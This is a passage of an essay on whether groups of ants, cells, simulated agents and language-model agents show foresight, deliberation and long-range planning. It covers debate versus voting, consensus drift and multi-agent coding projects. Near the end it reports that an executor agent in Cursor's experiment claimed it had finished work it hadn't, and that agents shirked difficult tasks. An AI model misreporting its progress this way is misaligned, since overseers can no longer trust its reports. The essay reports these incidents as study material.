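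No ant in this example predicts anything. Each one responds to the pheromone in front of it, which was left by ants that have already finished their trips. The method can still account for distant consequences, because the amount of pheromone an ant deposits depends on the length of its whole route. In a larger network, a first step that looks attractive but leads to a long detour ends up with less pheromone than a plainer one that leads to a shorter route. After enough rounds, most of the colony avoids the myopic trap described in the first section.

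It does this by sending ants into the trap and measuring the results. That works well when a failed attempt does little harm and the next attempt faces the same network. It doesn't work for a decision that a group can make only once. If the short route were going to collapse in the hundredth round, a warning sign at the entrance wouldn't change the first 99 rounds, because neither formula takes the sign as an input.

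The programmer also sets the objective. The colony looks for short routes because the second formula includes route length, *L*ₖ. If the programmer replaced length with danger, the same ants would look for safe routes, and they cannot determine which of the two objectives they should pursue.

### When the trail is a circle

Real ants can get trapped when they only follow a trail. Army ants are almost blind and find their way largely by following the scent of the ants in front. If the head of a column gets cut off and runs into its own trail, the ants can end up walking in a circle, known as an *ant mill*. Each lap renews the scent as it evaporates, so the trail persists, and many ants walk until they die of exhaustion.

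Each ant in the mill follows the strongest trail and adds to it, just as it does on a successful raid. To escape, an ant would need to notice that it had passed the same place before, or that it had been walking for hours without reaching anything. Programmers who use ant colony optimisation usually prevent mills by giving each simulated ant a list of the places it has visited and forbidding it to return to them. They also add pheromone only to finished routes. So part of the method's reliability comes from a person who foresaw the problem.

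### Ants and people with the same puzzle

It is usually hard to tell how much a swarm gains from working together, because a single ant and a colony rarely face the same task. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) found a task that single ants, colonies and people can all attempt, which is to move a T-shaped load through two narrow doorways. The obvious moves fail, including pushing the long end of the T straight through the first doorway, and the correct sequence of moves is indirect.

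The researchers built the puzzle at several sizes with the same proportions. Longhorn crazy ants, which are about 2.5 mm long, pulled a load that smelled of food towards their nest beyond the second door. People pulled a load with wheels and handles, alone or in groups of up to 26. Some groups could talk freely. Others wore masks and glasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling, much as the ants did.

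Larger groups of ants did much better. In *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, Giancotti reports the paper's finding that very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, groups of about seven solved it around half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it given enough attempts. People did better than ants on average, but grouping helped them far less. By Giancotti's reading of the results, about 60% of individual people solved it in under 13 attempts, compared with about 17% of the silent groups and 75% of the groups that talked.

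Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simple model. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds she loses her bearings and starts pulling in whichever direction the load is already moving, and this tendency is stronger in larger groups. A load with many ants on it therefore keeps its direction. When it hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening, somewhat like a person who gets through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. With only a few ants on it, the load wanders and keeps returning to the same dead ends.

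The researchers call this persistence a short-term collective memory. No ant remembers where the load was going, but the group's past movement usefully shapes its present movement. *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants* (Czaczkes, 2025) describes the memory as built into the patterns of interaction between ants, which makes it a fair example of a capacity that belongs to the group rather than to any member.

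This memory holds only a direction, though, and no record of which corners the group has already tried. Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants apply the same rules whatever the shape of the puzzle, so a group of 80 would presumably keep sliding along the walls even in a puzzle where that never works. According to *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023), simulations suggest that there is an ideal group size at which the group responds most strongly to an ant that knows the way. Beyond that size, the group's persistence makes it harder for a newcomer with better information to turn the load. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that the group escapes dead ends because individual ants know the way.

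The silent human groups failed for a different reason. Each person could imagine several moves ahead, but the group tended to try the most obvious move first. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* attributes this to people preferring to join the consensus rather than follow their own well-considered opinions. Force sensors on the handles showed that whoever pulled first set the direction and the rest quickly joined in. Talking removed this disadvantage but took a good deal of time, and the groups that talked still performed worse than their best member.

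So a group can lose foresight that its members have. The ants had no foresight, and they did better by following the majority.

### Clearing a path for a load that isn't coming

The same species does something that looks even more like foresight. While some ants drag a large piece of food home, others pick up pebbles that lie ahead of it on the way to the nest. The pebbles hinder only the load, not an ant walking alone.

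Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, replaced the pebbles with small beads and pinned the food in place. Over 25 trials they recorded the ants removing 292 beads, most often about 4 cm from the food on the side facing the nest. Clearing helps because beads slow the load. In another experiment, a load typically took 13 seconds to get through an empty corridor and 182 seconds through one that the ants first had to clear. The ants cleared far less when the food was crumbs they could carry singly, removing only 12 beads in six trials, compared with 259 in four trials with a single large piece.

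The ants seem to start clearing in response to fresh scent marks, rather than because they know a load is coming. In one closely observed trial, only 8 of the 18 ants that cleared beads had touched the food. In 97% of the cases where an ant began clearing, another ant had left a mark within 2 cm during the previous two seconds. Ants leave far more of these marks when they find food that is too big to carry alone, which is why the clearing usually happens when it is needed.

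The researchers then offered canned tuna oil, which makes the ants leave many marks but gives them nothing to carry as a team, and the ants still cleared beads.

Fonio and colleagues conclude that individual ants have no idea what the clearing is for, and that the anticipation belongs to the colony, with the scent marks representing the routes a load might take. The claim about individual ants is convincing, but whether the colony anticipates depends on what the word means. The colony does prepare for an event before it happens, using information that no single ant puts together. But foresight in the sense of comparing predictions would require the colony to behave differently when no load is coming, and the tuna oil result shows that it behaves the same way if the marks are there. Evolution probably took the place of such comparison by favouring colonies whose ants respond to marks in this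 way. Fonio and colleagues regard the ability to manipulate representations separately from acting as an important property of a cognitive system, but they did not test for it.

### Levin's case for goals at a larger scale

The biologist Michael Levin would find this standard too strict. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he argues that every known mind is a collective, since people too are made of cells that follow low-level rules. If a person can have goals that none of her cells has, we can't deny goals to a group just because its parts are simple.

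Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, defines an individual by its ability to pursue goals at some scale. A single cell deals with conditions in and around itself. Together, the cells of a salamander's leg can regrow the leg after an injury and stop when it is complete, even though a leg is of no use to any single cell. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* explains the *cognitive light cone*, which measures this scale by the limits in space and time on the goals an agent can represent and pursue.

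Levin's account also includes a mechanism by which cells start to act for a larger unit. Many cells are joined by gap junctions, channels through which molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* says that a cell can't tell whether a signal that arrives this way records something that happened to it or to its neighbour. If an injury sets off a burst of calcium that spreads through several cells, all of them now have information about the injury, and none can tell which cell was injured. They start to act for the larger unit because their information doesn't distinguish them from it.

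The objection is that a regrowing leg corrects errors relative to a fixed target, as a thermostat does, and neither can evaluate whether that target is a good one. Levin reasonably answers that the tissue stores the target and that it can be rewritten. In his laboratory's flatworm experiments, briefly disrupting the signals between cells caused pieces of worm to regrow with two heads. When researchers cut them later, the worms regrew two heads again, even though their genes had not changed.

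Still, researchers changed the worm's target from outside by disrupting a signal, much as a person resets a thermostat. The worm would have accepted a useless target as readily as a useful one. Levin's case is therefore good evidence that a group can have a goal on a scale that its members can't represent, but it is no evidence that such a group can revise its goal for a reason.

### Swarms whose members look ahead

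A designer can build some foresight into each unit instead of hoping that it emerges from simple ones. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated such a swarm, usually with 50 members moving on a flat plane. At each step, a member can go straight at one of three speeds or turn slightly left or right. It sees the others through a ring of 40 on/off sensors.

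A member chooses among the five moves by working through the positions it could reach over the next four steps and predicting what it would see from each, assuming that all the others keep moving straight. It then counts the distinct views that each first move could lead to and takes the move with the most. For example, if turning left leads to four positions with two distinct views and going straight leads to four positions with four distinct views, it goes straight. It stops following a path at a predicted collision, so moves that risk one tend to lead to fewer views.

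The members formed a tight group and moved in almost the same direction, although this rule does not specify flocking. Their alignment reached about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Collisions were typically 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control. With a horizon of fewer than four steps, members broke away more and more often, which is good evidence that looking ahead helped keep the group together.

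Each member has foresight, since it compares predicted consequences before it acts, but this does not show that the swarm has any. No member predicts where the flock will be in four steps or prefers one destination to another, and the flock's heading is a by-product of 50 separate attempts to keep a varied view. *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same kind of rule, notes that a member cannot control the others or where they will be. Its predictions about them are guesses, which are good mainly because the flock is already orderly. When Charlesworth and Turner started their agents too far apart or facing in too many directions, the swarm split into smaller groups.

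Small changes to the members' goals can also change the whole group's pattern. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) simulated agents with a closely related goal, which also rewards them for keeping many futures within reach. When each agent pursued this goal for itself, the agents formed two bands moving in opposite directions. An engineer who knew only that every member looks ahead and prefers to keep its options open could not have predicted which of the two patterns would appear.

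Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network on 10 million of their agents' decisions. The network receives only an agent's speed and its current and previous views, and it picks a move without simulating possible futures. Agents controlled by the network flocked in much the same way as the originals. Looking ahead had been necessary to find the behaviour, but once the network had copied it, the swarm could keep flocking without looking ahead, at least in situations like those in the training data.

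## Does agreement among AI agents show that they reasoned together?

Language-model agents that talk to one another often give reasons and end up agreeing. Their agreement alone doesn't show that the reasons persuaded them. They may also agree because they all leaned the same way to begin with, because the minority gave in to the majority, or because of who happened to speak first. Groups can even agree without exchanging reasons, as honeybee swarms do when they choose a nest.

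### How chance produces a consensus

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, describes a model in which agents can reach a consensus by luck alone. In the model, *N* agents have to settle on one of *K* names for an object. No name is better than another, and nobody rewards the agents for agreeing.

1. Each agent holds a probability for every name. At the start, all the probabilities are 1/*K*.
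2. Two agents meet at random, one as the speaker and the other as the listener.
3. The speaker draws a name at random from its own probabilities and sends it. In other versions of the model it draws *m* names and sends the whole list.
4. The listener moves towards the message at rate *α*, so that its new probabilities are (1 − *α*) × old probabilities + *α* × message. Then another pair meets.

Suppose there are two names, "dog" and "cat", and *α* is 0.5. A listener at 50/50 hears "cat" and moves to 75/25 in favour of "cat". It will then say "cat" three times out of four, and each time it does, its own listeners will move towards "cat" too. The original speaker was also at 50/50 and chose "cat" at random, but the other agents treated that choice as evidence. If speakers could send their exact probabilities instead of a word, a group that started at 50/50 would stay there.

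Tanaka tracks how far the group has got with a quantity *U*, the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities. It is 1/*K* when the group has no leaning and 1 when everyone uses the same name. If the agents stay fairly similar to each other, each interaction raises *U* on average by about

*α*²(1 − *U*) / (*mN*²).

The remaining distance from consensus, 1 − *U*, shrinks to about 37% of its value every *mN*²/*α*² interactions. The *N*² appears because a message moves one listener by an amount proportional to *α*, which moves the group's average in proportion to *α*/*N*, and *U* depends on the square of that change. A larger *m* slows the process because longer messages vary less by chance.

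With 10 agents, one name per message and *α* = 0.5, that characteristic time is 1 × 100 / 0.25 = 400 interactions. Starting from two equally likely names, the group needs about 640 interactions to reach *U* = 0.9. A group of 20 would need four times as many.

A slight bias changes who wins. Let *h* be the strength of the bias, so that with *h* = 0.01 an agent at 50/50 says "cat" 50.25% of the time. The probability that "cat" wins is then approximately

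1 / (1 + e^(−*mNh*/*α*)).

With *m* = 1 and *α* = 0.5 as before, "cat" wins about 54% of the time in a group of 8 and practically always in a group of 800. The random choices average out in a large group, but the bias always pushes in the same direction.

Tanaka found this pattern in groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800, a weak bias made "Cat" win consistently. In separate runs with made-up names, groups of *N* agents initially moved towards consensus at a speed roughly proportional to 1/*N*², and the time they took to reach it grew roughly with *N*². Both results held for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

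GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and Haiku 4.5, a small model, from October 2025, so their results don't show what the strongest current agents would do. That matters less here than usual, because the game gives a more capable agent nothing to reason about. The larger limitation is that the theoretical model has no right answers or arguments, and it assumes that all agents are alike and that any agent can meet any other. Tanaka compares it to the ideal gas law, a simple baseline on which richer theories can build.

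The model shows that agreement by itself is poor evidence of reasoning, even when groups reach the same answer every time. Someone who watched 20 groups of 800 agents all choose "Cat" might well conclude that the agents had found a reason to prefer it. But the model doesn't show that agents choosing a supplier for a factory are only drifting.

### Debate and voting

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether discussion brings a group closer to it. In a typical *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer alone, read each other's answers, revise their own for a few rounds, and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with voting on the first answers, using five agents and seven benchmarks that ranged from arithmetic to medical exam questions.

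| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Most of the gain came from voting, and debate then reduced it. On arithmetic, five Qwen agents that only voted were right 99% of the time, while five that debated for five rounds were right 67% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone. On the medical questions, debate did slightly better than voting with Qwen agents (about 84% against 82% when they had roles such as doctor and psychologist) but worse with Llama agents.

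Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's tally each time it reads that answer. Suppose an agent's tally is 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers from agents with the same tallies. On average three are right and two are wrong, so its tallies become 9 and 6, and its probability of being right is still 0.6. It might instead read five right answers, or only one, but the increases and decreases in its probability of being right cancel out on average. Mathematicians call this a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The result holds for an agent if its peers on average believe the right answer as strongly as it does.

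Voting helps because it combines independent answers. If each of five agents is right with probability 0.6 and there are two possible answers, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Debate makes the answers less independent. If the five talk until they all agree and their average accuracy stays the same, the group is right only 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so the theorem mostly describes what happens when nobody deliberates. But real agents behaved roughly as the theorem predicts, in that their average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. These agents were small models from 2024, although a spot check with a 32-billion-parameter model also found no clear advantage for debate.

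Choi and colleagues then tried to improve debate by making the agents more conformist. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the previous majority kept it. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised average accuracy over five rounds of debate by about five percentage points, but neither did as well as a plain vote. A design change can therefore make a group more accurate even though its members do less thinking of their own.

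### When debate does help

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat majority voting under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because they assume different things about how agents use each other's responses. In Hu and colleagues' model, agents use those responses to infer something about the underlying problem.

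Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an exact account of where a gain would have to come from:

gain over voting = *HR* + *MI* − *VL*

*H* is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and *R* is the fraction of these that debate corrects. *M* is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and *I* is the fraction of these that debate solves anyway. *V* is the share on which the vote was already right, and *L* is the fraction of these that debate makes wrong. Suppose the vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, a minority of agents has the answer to 15 more, and no agent has the answer to the last 15. If debate corrects 8 of the first 15, solves 1 of the last 15, and makes 4 of the 70 wrong, the group's accuracy rises by five percentage points.

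In Zhao and colleagues' model, evidence for an answer acts like extra supporters, so a correct minority can win only if its evidence more than makes up for its smaller numbers. If one agent is right, three share the same wrong answer, and no agent favored either answer beforehand, the evidence for the right answer has to be worth more than two supporters.

One test kept the candidate answers fixed and changed the evidence that an agent read about them. Correct evidence changed both the probabilities the model assigned to each answer and its final answer. This is close to the test for deliberation in the first section, and it is probably the best evidence here that arguments can partly determine what agents conclude. In other tests, letting the agents interact before the final step produced better results than having the same step choose directly among their first answers, so the gain did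 not come only from that step choosing well.

The size of the benefit is less clear. Qwen3-4B gained more from debate than the older Qwen2.5-3B, which gained little. With a budget of 20 responses per method, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with ordinary debate and 71.6% with voting. But most of this difference comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Over the other seven sets, the average difference is only 0.8 percentage points.

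Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, identify two conditions under which debate works better. The first is variety in the initial answers, which makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. They sampled extra answers and started the debate with a subset that included as many different ones as possible. The second is confidence that reflects whether an answer is right. They trained agents to score their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, rewarding high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones, and to use each other's scores. With these changes, debate beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) similarly argues that training can help by making an agent's private criticism of what it reads favour the truth, so that its beliefs move toward the truth on average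 instead of staying level.

These results show that Choi and colleagues' finding does not hold for all debates, but some are stronger evidence of deliberation than others. Deferring to another agent because it reports a confidence of 9 out of 10 may be sensible, but an agent that does so hasn't weighed the other agent's reasons and would defer just as readily if there were none.

### Coordination without conversation

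Accuracy is one way to look for a group's contribution, and Riedl's guessing game from the first section offers another. Its agents try to reach a hidden total without seeing each other's guesses, so no argument can pass between them. Besides measuring the group as a whole, Riedl looks at pairs of agents. He divides the information that two agents' present guesses give about both of their next guesses into four parts:

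total information = only from A + only from B + the same from either + synergy

*Synergy* is information available only from two agents together. For example, suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the next round depends only on whether they matched. One agent's choice alone doesn't help predict the next round, but both choices together fully determine it, so all the information is synergy.

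Short records of behaviour can appear to show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the real records with shuffled copies. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess, which destroys any stable roles. The other shifted the agents' records in time against each other, which keeps each agent's habits but breaks the link between the agents.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents got only the rules. In the second, each also got a persona with a job, a personality and values. In the third, they got personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do and how their own actions might affect the group. Pairs showed more synergy than the shuffled data in all three conditions. However, the guesses of three agents together revealed much about how far off the group would be in the next round only when the agents got the instruction.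 Even then, three agents revealed about as much as the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this to the agents all adjusting to the group's total, the only thing they had feedback about, and not forming more complicated arrangements.

The evidence has some weak points. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups differed significantly from shuffled data, which is about what chance would produce at a 5% threshold. The effect appears when the groups are pooled. The instruction also did not significantly change how often groups found the number. Synergy predicted success only in groups whose members also shared a good deal of information about where the group was heading. Reasoning about others can also get in the way. Agents running on Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops while trying to work out what the others would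 do.

The instruction therefore seems to have changed how the agents coordinated, but it is less clear that this improved the result. Synergy is also a poor measure of deliberation. These agents could show it without exchanging any reasons, and a group that reached a shared conclusion by arguing might show very little, because each member would provide much the same information as the others.

### Debate inside one model

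Something like an exchange of reasons can take place within a single model. *Reasoning models* write out long working before they answer, and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that this working often reads like a conversation. The study compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but was not trained to reason in this way, on 8,262 problems. Another language model judged the working. R1's was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers, and about 21 points more likely to contain a switch of perspective, even when the working was of similar length. On one chemistry problem, R1's working included objections to its own assumptions and tried alternatives, while V3's went straight to a wrong answer.

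Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style matters by altering a model's internal activity. They used a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. One feature responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened it in a small version of R1 while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

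The model with the stronger feature argued with itself more, but it also checked its results much more often. A word like "Oh!" might help simply because a model tends to recheck its arithmetic after writing it. In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar habits, but the rest could have causes other than debate.

A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers first trained small models on correct worked solutions to the same problems, written either as dialogues between characters or as monologues. They then rewarded the models for solving Countdown puzzles. After 150 steps, a Llama model first trained on dialogues reached about 40% accuracy, compared with 18% for one first trained on monologues. A Qwen model that wasn't first trained on either format also began to question and contradict itself as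 it improved, although the rewards depended only on accuracy and correct formatting. It rarely reconciled the conflicting views, so the perspectives it produced seem to have competed more than they worked together.

This supports the idea that objections and replies can improve an answer, at least on puzzles where a model can check whether it has succeeded. It is weaker evidence about groups, because the voices all come from one model and share the same text, so none has information that the others lack. Kim and colleagues don't take a position on whether R1 simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

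The finding also calls for a stricter test of agent teams. If one model's reasoning already includes opposing arguments, a team of such models should be compared with a single model with the same budget. The team's members may also have settled the question in their private reasoning before they sent the first message.

### Could a group monitor its own thinking?

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that a group of agents could have *metacognition* even if its members do not. Metacognition is the ability to notice faults in one's own reasoning and change how one works. They say present language models are bad at this, partly because the models answer confidently when they lack the information.

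Miehling and colleagues propose a mechanism in which AI agents make predictions and estimate how sure they are. The agents share these estimates, and each adjusts its own confidence in response. Over time, the group builds a shared picture of what it does and doesn't know. The proposal is based on studies of people, who calibrate their confidence this way when they work together. Miehling and colleagues report no experiment on AI agents, and they say the ability would not appear automatically.

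Simple arithmetic supports part of the claim. Suppose five agents answer questions with two possible answers, each is independently right 60% of the time, and none can tell when it is wrong. When they split 3–2, the majority is right 60% of the time. When they are unanimous, they are right about 88% of the time. The vote count therefore contains information about the group's reliability that no member has. A group that rechecked every 3–2 decision would be monitoring itself in a modest but useful way.

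Disagreement is a useful warning only while the agents are independent. If they talk before voting, the random drift in Tanaka's model can turn a 3–2 split into a unanimous vote without making it any more likely to be right, so the group should record votes before discussion begins. If the agents share a bias, they may be unanimous and wrong from the start.

Something also has to act on the warning that a close vote gives. If a fixed rule sends close votes back for checking, the designer foresaw the problem and the group only follows the rule. If an agent reads the tally and works out what went wrong, at least one member can reason about the group's thinking. Miehling and colleagues could reply, perhaps rightly, that people's self-monitoring also depends on parts of the brain that do simpler things. But their mechanism needs members that can estimate their own uncertainty, which is already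 a kind of self-monitoring. Zhu and colleagues had to train each of their agents individually to do this.

To test whether a group can reflect on its reasoning when no member can, researchers could ask it to choose which of its answers to recheck. They would check whether it catches more errors than its best member would alone, and more than a simple count of the first votes would reveal. They could then swap the members' confidence reports between questions, keeping everything else the same. If the group got worse at finding its errors, it must have been using those reports. It is reasonable to believe that groups can carry information about their own errors, but until someone runs this experiment, it is too early to conclude that they can reflect in this way.

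### Telling deliberation from chance, bias and conformity

The test in the first section separates the effect of better arguments from the effect of more supporters. Chance and bias require separate controls.

| Possible cause of agreement | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Only the random draws and who speaks first | Different runs have different winners, especially in small groups |
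| Shared bias | The names and order of the options, or the underlying model | The winner changes although the arguments are the same |
| Conformity | The number of agents on each side, with the same arguments | The winner follows the numbers |
| Deliberation | The quality of the arguments, with the same answers and numbers | The winner follows the better argument |

A real group will probably show a mixture of these, so the experiment should measure how strong each one is. It could start with one agent against seven and add supporters to the minority until the group switches, first with a weak argument and then with a good one. If the group switches at four supporters with the weak argument and at two with the good one, the better reasoning was worth two votes. Each combination of argument and number of supporters needs many runs, since Tanaka's results suggest that eight agents can change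 their answer from one run to the next for no apparent reason.

The experimenters also need a bad argument that is as long, fluent and confident as the good one but contains an error the agents are able to find. If a group changes its choice equally often after either argument, it is responding to style. Asking each agent for its preference before the discussion would also help, because it shows how much of the final agreement already existed.

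Finally, the researchers should give all the arguments to one agent that was not in the discussion and ask it to decide. If it chooses the better-supported option as often as the group does, the arguments mattered, but the group was needed only to produce them.

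## Can a group of AI agents make long plans and carry them out?

A group that argues well about one question may still be bad at long projects, where members act for days or weeks on information the others lack. Planning for such a group is much harder than planning for one agent, even when every member wants the same thing. Teams of language-model agents still finished some large software projects in 2026, largely because somebody arranged the work so that the agents rarely needed to know what the others had seen.

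### Why separate views make planning harder

Suppose two robots are pushing a heavy box across a warehouse, and each sees only what its own camera shows. Researchers describe such problems with a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, such as where the box and the robots are
- the actions that each robot can take
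- the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both robots do
- the observations that each robot can receive, which may reveal only part of the state
- a reward at each step, which the robots share.

A plan for one robot gives an action for every sequence of observations that this robot might make. It can't depend on what the other robot observes. A joint plan is a pair of such plans, and the best joint plan has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

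The number of joint plans grows very quickly. Suppose two robots each have two actions and two possible observations, and each acts once before it observes anything. A three-step plan for one robot needs seven choices: one for the first step, two for the second (one per possible observation) and four for the third (one per possible pair of observations). With two options for each choice, each robot has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, so there are 128² = 16,384 joint plans.

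| Steps | Choices per robot | Plans per robot | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

These numbers don't fully explain the difficulty, though. A single controller that received both cameras' images and moved both robots would have four pairs of actions and four pairs of observations, which gives about 4.4 trillion possible plans over three steps. Its problem is still easier, because it can deal with each history separately. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates how likely each state is after a given history and picks the best pair of actions.

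Two separate robots can't do this. The best action for one depends on what the other is about to do, which depends on observations the first robot hasn't seen. Each robot therefore has to choose an action that suits many possible histories of the other.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the online edition of work whose journal version appeared in 2002, proved how much harder this makes the problem. They asked whether any joint plan reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. (They let each agent observe something before every action, which would make the numbers in the table larger.)

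For one agent with a partial view, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown in 1987 that this question is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can answer with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues showed that for two or more agents it is *NEXP-complete*, or among the hardest for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no method can answer every case of the question for two or more agents in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. They suspect the same is true for one agent but have not proved it.

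Their proof turns the problem into a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents learns the position of one square on a large board and must name a tile to put there. Rules determine which tiles can lie next to each other. The agents lose if their two tiles break a rule, or if they see the same square and name different tiles. Neither knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of winning only if they agreed beforehand on a legal tiling of the whole board. The agents learn their positions one binary digit at a time, so forty steps are enough for a board with more than a million squares.

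With three or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state. So planning for a group can be very hard even when its members together have all the information they need. It remains hard even if one outsider with a full description of the problem writes all the plans in advance, which is the case Bernstein and colleagues analysed.

However, these results are about finding the best plan in the worst case. Planning may be much easier for a team that accepts a decent plan, or whose members' tasks barely affect each other.

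### What communication can fix

If the two agents in the tiling puzzle could talk before naming their tiles, they would need only two tiles that suited those two squares. More generally, if agents could share every observation instantly, perfectly and without any penalty, each would know everything any of them had seen. They could all calculate the same best combination of actions, with an agreed rule for ties, and behave like the single controller, so the Dec-POMDP would become an ordinary one-agent problem.

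Real communication is more limited. Bernstein and colleagues point out that communicating may take up time that robots could have spent pushing the box. Language-model agents also have to read what the others send. Carlini's 16 agents generated 140 million tokens, far more than any one of them could take in at once, so each could know only a small part of what the team had found.

Agents therefore rely on summaries, and the writer of a summary has to guess what a later reader will need. Anthropic says, in its account of how it designs long-running coding systems, that a fresh agent can properly continue another agent's work only if the handoff note contains enough about the state of that work. Even an accurate message can mislead, as happened on HiddenBench when agents passed on conclusions instead of facts. The agents also have to plan what to tell each other and when, which a single controller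 never has to do.

### Agents with equal standing

Carlini's compiler team had no orchestrator, but Carlini specified some of the design and gave several agents ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the project's structure. The rest chose their own tasks for two weeks. Agents often kept notes on failed approaches and remaining work, but nothing in his account suggests that they compared different ways to complete the compiler.

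For most of the project, the agents didn't need to make long plans. Hundreds of tests could fail independently, and an agent could usually fix one without knowing what the other agents were doing. After the team passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile.

The arrangement worked less well when the parts depended on each other. Besides the collisions on the Linux kernel, new features began to break old ones near the end of the project, and this continued to be a problem after Carlini added automatic checks. The agents also failed to fit the code for one early stage of starting Linux on a PC into the 32 kilobytes that Linux allows, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage.

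The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner's review is a useful outside check because Carlini works for the company that makes Claude.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had worse results when its agents had equal status. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes a team of agents that coordinated through a single shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

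The lock probably caused some of this, since Carlini's agents used a separate small file for each task. But a deeper problem remained after Cursor replaced the lock with a method that let agents read freely and rejected only outdated changes. The agents avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work.

Equal standing among the agents is a plausible cause of this. A difficult change takes longer and is more likely to conflict with another agent's, while the benefit goes to the whole project. However, the two companies used different models on different tasks, so controlled comparisons of team structures are better evidence about the cause.

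### Planners and workers

Cursor next gave the agents different roles, and needed several attempts to find a good division. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes one version in which a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, an executor supervised workers, and a judge decided whether to start another cycle. The slowest worker held up the others, and agents that had gone in a bad direction often couldn't correct themselves until the next cycle.

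Cursor then let the executor plan as it went along. With so many jobs to do, the executor stopped delegating enough, did some of the work itself and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the entire goal but writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which can delegate in turn. Workers carry out single tasks without knowing about the wider project. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes concerns and unexpected findings, and the planner can then change the next steps.

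A system of this kind worked on a web browser for about a week, with several hundred agents running simultaneously at its peak. It wrote over a million lines of code, and according to Lin nobody intervened once it had started. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's researchers were testing whether a team could work for days without drifting from its task, and that they concluded it mostly could. Lin later acknowledged that the browser fell far short of polished software. In another experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one user-interface framework to another. The result passed the automatic checks but still needed careful review.

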